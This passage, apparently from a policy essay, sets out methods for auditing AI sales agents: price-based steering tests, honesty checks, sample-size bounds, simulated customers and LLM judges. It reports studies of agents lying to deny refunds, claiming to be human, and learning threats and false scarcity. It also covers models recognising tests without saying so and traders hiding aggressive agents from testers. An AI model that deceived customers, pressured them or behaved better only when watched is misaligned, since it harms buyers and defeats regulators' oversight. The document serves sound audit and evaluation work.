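An outsider can't change a shop's margins, so either the trader has to provide a test copy of the agent or the tester has to wait for a change that happens anyway, such as the start of a sponsor's campaign. Waiting gives weaker evidence, because the shop may change its prices or stock in the same week. With a test copy, the tester must change the information the agent actually uses. If the system prompt names a laptop to promote, swapping the margins in a database will have no effect and the agent will wrongly pass.

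A recommendation rate is also a poor measure of how strong the steering is. An agent that recommends the profitable laptop every time may be using profit only to break ties, or it may recommend that laptop even at a much worse price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, addressed a similar problem in tests of AI systems that choose products for people. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

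Six of the sentences and framings looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of the choices, but the price rise that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $900 laptop, that is about $14 to $193. Each of these measurements took 1,152 choices, with 24 repetitions at each of eight prices for six pairs of products. A tester could measure a sales agent's steering in the same way, by raising the price of the sponsored laptop until the agent stops favouring it. The tester would also have to vary the order of the products, because models tend to favour whichever comes first.

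An agent can steer customers without recommending anything, as the book chatbots did when they described rival titles flatly. The tester should also compare the length of the two descriptions, the number of caveats in each, and how often each refers to the customer's needs. If these change when the margins change, the agent is steering.

An outsider can test suitability more easily, because the ordinary chat is enough. The tester sends some customers whom the product fits and others whom it doesn't. For the $150 warranty, the tester could send three versions of the student who cycles with her laptop. One has no other insurance. Another says early on that her family's home insurance covers drops. The last has the same insurance but mentions it only if the agent asks.

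If the agent recommends the warranty to 80% of the uninsured students and 75% of those who mentioned their insurance, it is hardly using what customers tell it. The students who wait to be asked about insurance show how often the agent asks. The test also needs the uninsured students, because otherwise an agent that never recommended a warranty would get a perfect score.

### Refusals, false claims and grief

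Pressure is the simplest rule violation to test. The test customer declines with "No thanks", repeats it after every further offer and finally says goodbye. The tester counts the offers made after the first refusal and any made after the goodbye. In a second test, the customer raises an objection instead of refusing, such as "Isn't that expensive?", to check that the agent still answers reasonable doubts. The test customer also has to reach the payment page and give a working email address, so that the tester sees any offers made at the checkout or by email.

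To test honesty, the tester asks about prices, stock, warranty cover and returns, and compares each answer with the catalogue at that moment. A tester from outside the company sees only the public part of the catalogue. She can check "this warranty covers drops" against the published terms. "This is the last one" is harder to check, although trying to add five to the basket sometimes shows whether there are more. Vague praise is even harder to check. El and Zou based their automated check of sales pitches on the US ban on deceptive practices, and put "high-quality materials" in a grey area between true and misleading.

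A false answer may be a lie or a mistake. A better catalogue will correct a mistake but won't stop an agent from lying when it already has the right answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a benchmark that separates lies from mistakes. A model first reads a company's policy and a customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to her card. The benchmark scores the model for deception only if it answers this question correctly.

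The model then talks to a simulated customer as the company's agent. It has a private business objective that favours refusing the refund, but no instruction to lie. A second model judges the conversation, and a false claim counts only if the judge can quote the exact words. The researchers also run the conversation without that objective, to measure how often the model makes false claims anyway. In 48 of the 112 cases, refusing is the correct answer, so a model can't do well by approving every refund.

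Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims when given only the business objective, while others did so in several kinds of case. Most deceived considerably more when explicitly told to deny the customer's entitlement. These cases concern refunds, bills and debts, but the same method could test a shop's sales agent. A tester could ask the agent in one chat, "Does the warranty cover a cracked screen?" and write in another that she'll buy the warranty if it covers cracked screens. If the agent usually answers correctly in the first chat and wrongly in the second, it probably doesn't lack the information.

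The tester should also ask in many different ways whether the seller is a machine. *RealityTest*, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 3,152 questions that 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke for this purpose. Only 31% of the people asked directly. Others tried questions like "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?" The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in how the models answered, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. A regulator who tests every shop with the same "Are you a robot?" will therefore get misleading results, and a trader could easily prepare its agent for that one question.

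To test how the agent treats vulnerable customers, the tester runs pairs of conversations that differ only in one remark. One customer mentions that her father died last month or that she is behind on her rent, and the other mentions that she has just moved house. The tester then compares how often the agent makes another offer after a refusal, how expensive its recommendations are, and whether it brings up the death or the overdue rent when selling.

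*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) shows that tone would be a poor measure of whether an agent keeps the rules, though the study was not designed to test this. It simulated 6,000 conversations with ordinary AI assistants, using 15 styles of reply for the human side, and labelled the persuasive techniques in the assistants' messages. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of messages about mental health and in 19.6% overall, but much of that difference may be ordinary kindness. At least one persuasive technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 messages, so a tester who only checked for persuasion would fail every agent. It is much more worrying if a customer who is behind on her rent gets more offers, or more expensive ones, than a customer who has moved house.

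### How many clean conversations are enough?

If a tester reads *n* of an agent's messages and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be above zero. If each message independently has a probability *p* of containing a violation, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. This bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester therefore needs about 3,000 messages without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

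Each violation the tester finds raises the number.

| Violations found | 95% upper bound | Turns needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

The same calculation applies to the audit of 2,000 Javo conversations, in which Tannenbaum reports a banned pressure tactic in 0.01% of the agent's turns. If each conversation had four agent turns, the auditors read 8,000 turns. One violation among them gives an upper bound of about 0.06% on the violation rate, which is below the trial's limit of 0.1%.

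A rate of 0.01% is still not negligible when about 452,000 visitors talked to Javo. If each had one conversation, the agent sent about 1.8 million messages, of which about 180 would have contained a banned tactic, or about 1,070 at the upper bound of the rate. Neither number includes offers made after a refusal.

It is also doubtful that turns are independent. An agent that invents a shortage in one message may well repeat it in the next, and an agent that hasn't invented one early in a conversation will probably not do so later. Counting conversations instead of turns is safer, but it raises the number of clean conversations needed from 750 to 3,000.

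An auditor can test a rule about refusals only in conversations where the customer refuses something. If one customer in ten plainly refuses something, the auditor would have to go through 30,000 real conversations to find 3,000 refusals, while a mystery shopper who always refuses would need only 3,000 conversations.

A large audit can still provide very little evidence about one trader. The 2,000 conversations came from 100 websites, about 20 from each. Twenty clean conversations on one site rule out only a violation rate above about 14%. The auditors also found no unauthorised offers by Javo, but 2,000 clean conversations rule out only a rate above 0.15%. The trial's rules required a pause when unauthorised offers on a site exceeded 0.1% of conversations, so an audit of this size could have missed a rate high enough to trigger a pause.

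Serious misconduct is much easier to catch. If a new system prompt makes an agent pressure customers in 5% of conversations, 59 test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A regulator could therefore hold about 60 test conversations a week with each large trader's agent, and reserve the tests with thousands of conversations for traders it already suspects.

### Simulated customers who are too polite

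Fixed scripts work well for testing refusals, but they soon sound strange in longer conversations, such as one about which laptop to buy. Those tests need a simulated customer that can improvise. Simulated customers are unrealistic, though, mainly because they don't leave as readily as real customers do.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At three points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the text so far and a profile of the customer, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

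The simulation was accurate for people who went on to buy but far too agreeable for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and considered the offer in 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for simulated non-buyers. Real non-buyers wrote "not now" and stopped, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient barely narrowed the gap in accuracy between buyers and non-buyers, and it made the simulated buyers too reluctant.

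All of this evidence comes from one unusual service, whose customers were mostly parents looking for a match for a grown-up child, so the size of the error may differ for laptop sales. But if a simulated customer refuses too rarely, a test of pressure will make the agent look better behaved than it is, because it can't ignore refusals the customer never makes. The simplest solution is to combine the two methods by having a language model write most of the customer's messages while a fixed script determines when she refuses and when she leaves.

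### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks exist for AI sales agents, but they mostly score how well an agent sells, not how well it follows rules. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SalesLLM, the benchmark behind Javo's sales scores. It has 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English, covering consumer goods and financial services, with customers who range from cooperative to hostile. For half of an agent's score, a small model trained on 19,178 real marketing dialogues judges how willing to buy the customer seems at the end. For the other half, a language model rates whether the agent won a commitment, agreed on a next step, found out what it needed to know and resolved objections.

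Su and colleagues tested 15 models as sellers with two simulated customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and CustomerLM, a model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations with human participants. CustomerLM slipped into the seller's role in 8.8% of its messages, compared with 17.44% for GPT-4o. The sellers' scores with the two customers had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese but only 0.24 in English, which means that in English one set of scores accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. In Chinese, the small model GLM-4-9B ranked eighth with GPT-4o as the customer and first with CustomerLM.

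In one of their examples, a customer asked for time, and the agent came back with a limited-time discount, then added claims about popularity and scarcity. CustomerLM went from politely putting the agent off to refusing outright. GPT-4o tends to stay polite under such pressure, so the same tactics would have seemed harmless. A regulator who relies on a single simulated customer may therefore be measuring how that customer tends to react as much as how the agent behaves. A result is more trustworthy if it holds with at least two customers built on different models, and if a smaller set of tests by real people gives a similar result.

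*SmartSalesBench* (2026) focuses on difficult customers. It simulates 13,680 conversations with buyers who have resistant personalities, and tracks their resistance throughout by averaging scores from three small language models. Tannenbaum describes 12 such buyers and 15 smartphones, with up to 20 turns per conversation.

High scores on these two benchmarks don't show that an agent follows the rules, and may sometimes be a sign that it breaks them. An agent that accepts the first "no thanks" gives up a chance to win the commitment that SalesLLM rewards. Su and colleagues also noticed agents offering unauthorized discounts, apparently to win the sale. The version of Javo without training on limits scored slightly higher on both benchmarks than the version the company deployed. A regulator could still reuse the scenarios and simulated customers but score the conversations for violations.

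*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for manipulative behaviour with 660 prompts designed to provoke it. The prompts cover six categories, including favouring the developer's own products, trying to befriend the user, and changing the meaning of a text that the user wants rephrased. Three language models labelled the replies of 14 models. On average, 48% of the replies contained the behaviour being tested, from 13% for flattering the user's opinions to 79% for changing the meaning of a text. Replies favoured the developer's own products in 29% of the relevant tests.

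All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. Each test is also a single prompt and a single reply, so it can't show what a sales agent does after a second refusal. Kran and colleagues note that they did not cover confirmshaming or nagging, and that they couldn't systematically test models with companies' private system prompts. A trader could therefore use a model with an excellent score and instruct it to pressure customers, and the score would not reflect those instructions.

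### When the test gives the wrong answer

Reading 100,000 test messages by hand is impractical, so a language model has to judge most of them. When violations are rare, most of the messages flagged by even a good judge are false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 messages contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 messages that contain a violation and 999 that don't, so only about 8% of the flagged messages will be real violations. People therefore need to read every flagged message, which is still far less work than reading all 100,000. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged messages to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

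An AI judge can also favour models from its own company. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards Google than the other two judges did. A regulator should avoid a judge from the same company as the agent's model, or at least use several judges and check where they disagree.

The judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), which also examines matchmaking sales to parents, treats an agent as manipulative when it overrides a rejection and does not penalise urgency otherwise. The human sellers all used urgency based on scarcity, and some customers were elderly parents who bought impulsively late at night. Under this scoring, an agent could invent a deadline for a tired customer who never refused and lose no points. A regulator has to treat false urgency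 as a separate violation.

The agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. This is one reason for the warning in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so a tester can't rely on the model to mention it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, an examination of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Anthropic has said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour.

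These were safety tests of general models, often in contrived situations. A chat about a laptop looks much more like everyday use, and it is unknown whether sales agents behave better when they suspect a test. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by copying the spelling mistakes, short replies and abrupt endings of real customers. They can also compare the results with real conversations. If an agent makes a second offer to 2% of test customers who refuse and 15% of real ones, the test customers are probably too easy to recognise, or unrealistic in some other way.

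A dishonest trader can detect tests with ordinary website software, without needing a model that recognises them. In the Javo trial, the software excluded suspected bots from the results by looking for visitors who never scrolled, stayed less than a second or came from the internet addresses of data centres. A trader could use the same signals to send suspected testers to a gentler agent. Tannenbaum's system also showed returning visitors the same version of the site, so a tester who always used the same browser would have seen only one agent. Testers therefore need ordinary home connections and a fresh browser profile for each conversation.

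The trader can also change the system prompt the day after an audit. Javo's developers froze the model and the prompts before the trial began, but a shop can't freeze its agent for a year, because it has to correct mistakes and add products. It would help to run small tests on random dates and to require the trader to store a fingerprint of the prompt, the model version and the product ranking with every conversation. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes whenever anyone edits the text. An inspector could then check, without reading the prompt, whether customers in December got the same agent that passed the test in June.

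### Chats, logs and instructions

Salvi and colleagues point out that a conversational seller is hard to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. How much access an outsider needs depends on the suspected violation.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat | Repeated offers, claims that contradict public information, advice that ignores the customer's answers | Margins, sponsorship and the treatment of real customers | Anyone |
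| Logs of real conversations | How often violations happen, and to which customers | The reason for them | The trader, an auditor it hires, an authority or a court |
| System prompts, product ranking and training targets | Whether the trader instructed or rewarded the agent to favour a product | How the agent behaves in practice | The trader, an authority or a court, sometimes only through the vendor |

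Anyone who can open the shop's website can test the chat, including consumer groups, journalists and competitors. The tests don't expose any real customer's data. They mainly burden the shop, which pays for the replies and gets distorted sales figures. A shop might ban automated visitors in its terms of use, so lawmakers may want to protect testers who limit their traffic and don't place fake orders.

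The chat transcript is enough to enforce a limit on repeated offers, but rarely enough to prove steering. A tester may notice that an agent describes a $900 laptop more warmly than a $600 one, but the shop can reply that the $900 laptop is better. To test that explanation, the tester needs either the agent's prompt or the test copy in which the two laptops' profit margins are swapped.

Chat logs record what happened to real customers who were upset, confused or in debt, not just to a program imitating them. A consumer authority with the power to require documents could demand these logs, much as Emma Sleep has to give the CMA data on its timers. A consumer group has no such power, but it could ask volunteers to send in their own chats. In the EU, customers can request the personal data a shop holds about them, which should usually include the conversation. However, people who felt cheated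 are more likely to volunteer, so the chats would not be a representative sample.

Logs also pose the greatest privacy risk. The most useful conversations for a test of vulnerability are those in which customers wrote about illness, grief or money. Removing names and addresses helps, but automated removal misses some personal data. In a sample of 2,500 from Javo's training data, 0.16% still contained some afterward. At that rate, so would about 720 of the 452,000 conversations in the trial. Even without a name, a customer who mentions her employer, her town and her father's death may be easy to identify. Partly for privacy reasons, Su and colleagues withheld the data they used to train CustomerLM, which makes their work harder to check.

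An authority could check a trader's logs without copying them by running its own software at the trader, under supervision, and taking away only the counts and the flagged messages. This works well for counting offers made after a refusal, but in a dispute about a grieving customer, somebody has to read the conversation. It would make sense to require a stated suspicion before an inspector reads whole conversations, and to delete them when the case ends.

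System prompts usually contain no customer data, so the objection to disclosing them is commercial. A shop may have spent weeks writing its prompt, and competitors would like to see it. That is a good reason not to publish prompts, but a weak reason to withhold them from an inspector, since an authority can keep them confidential while it investigates.

An instruction in the prompt like "do not let the customer leave without the warranty" would settle most arguments about what the trader intended. A harmless prompt is much weaker evidence of innocence. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. In *EvoEmo* (2025), selling agents optimised for profit in simulated price negotiations learned to threaten a price rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and to make false claims about a product's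 condition or the demand for it.

An inspector who suspects that an agent learned to break the rules in training has to examine what the training rewarded, and it may be that only the vendor knows this. A law that covers only the shop could therefore leave the most important records with a vendor in another country. One solution is to let a shop use a rented agent only if the contract gives authorities access to the agent's training targets. Checking the labels on the training data also raises a privacy problem, because each label is attached to a customer's conversation with a seller.
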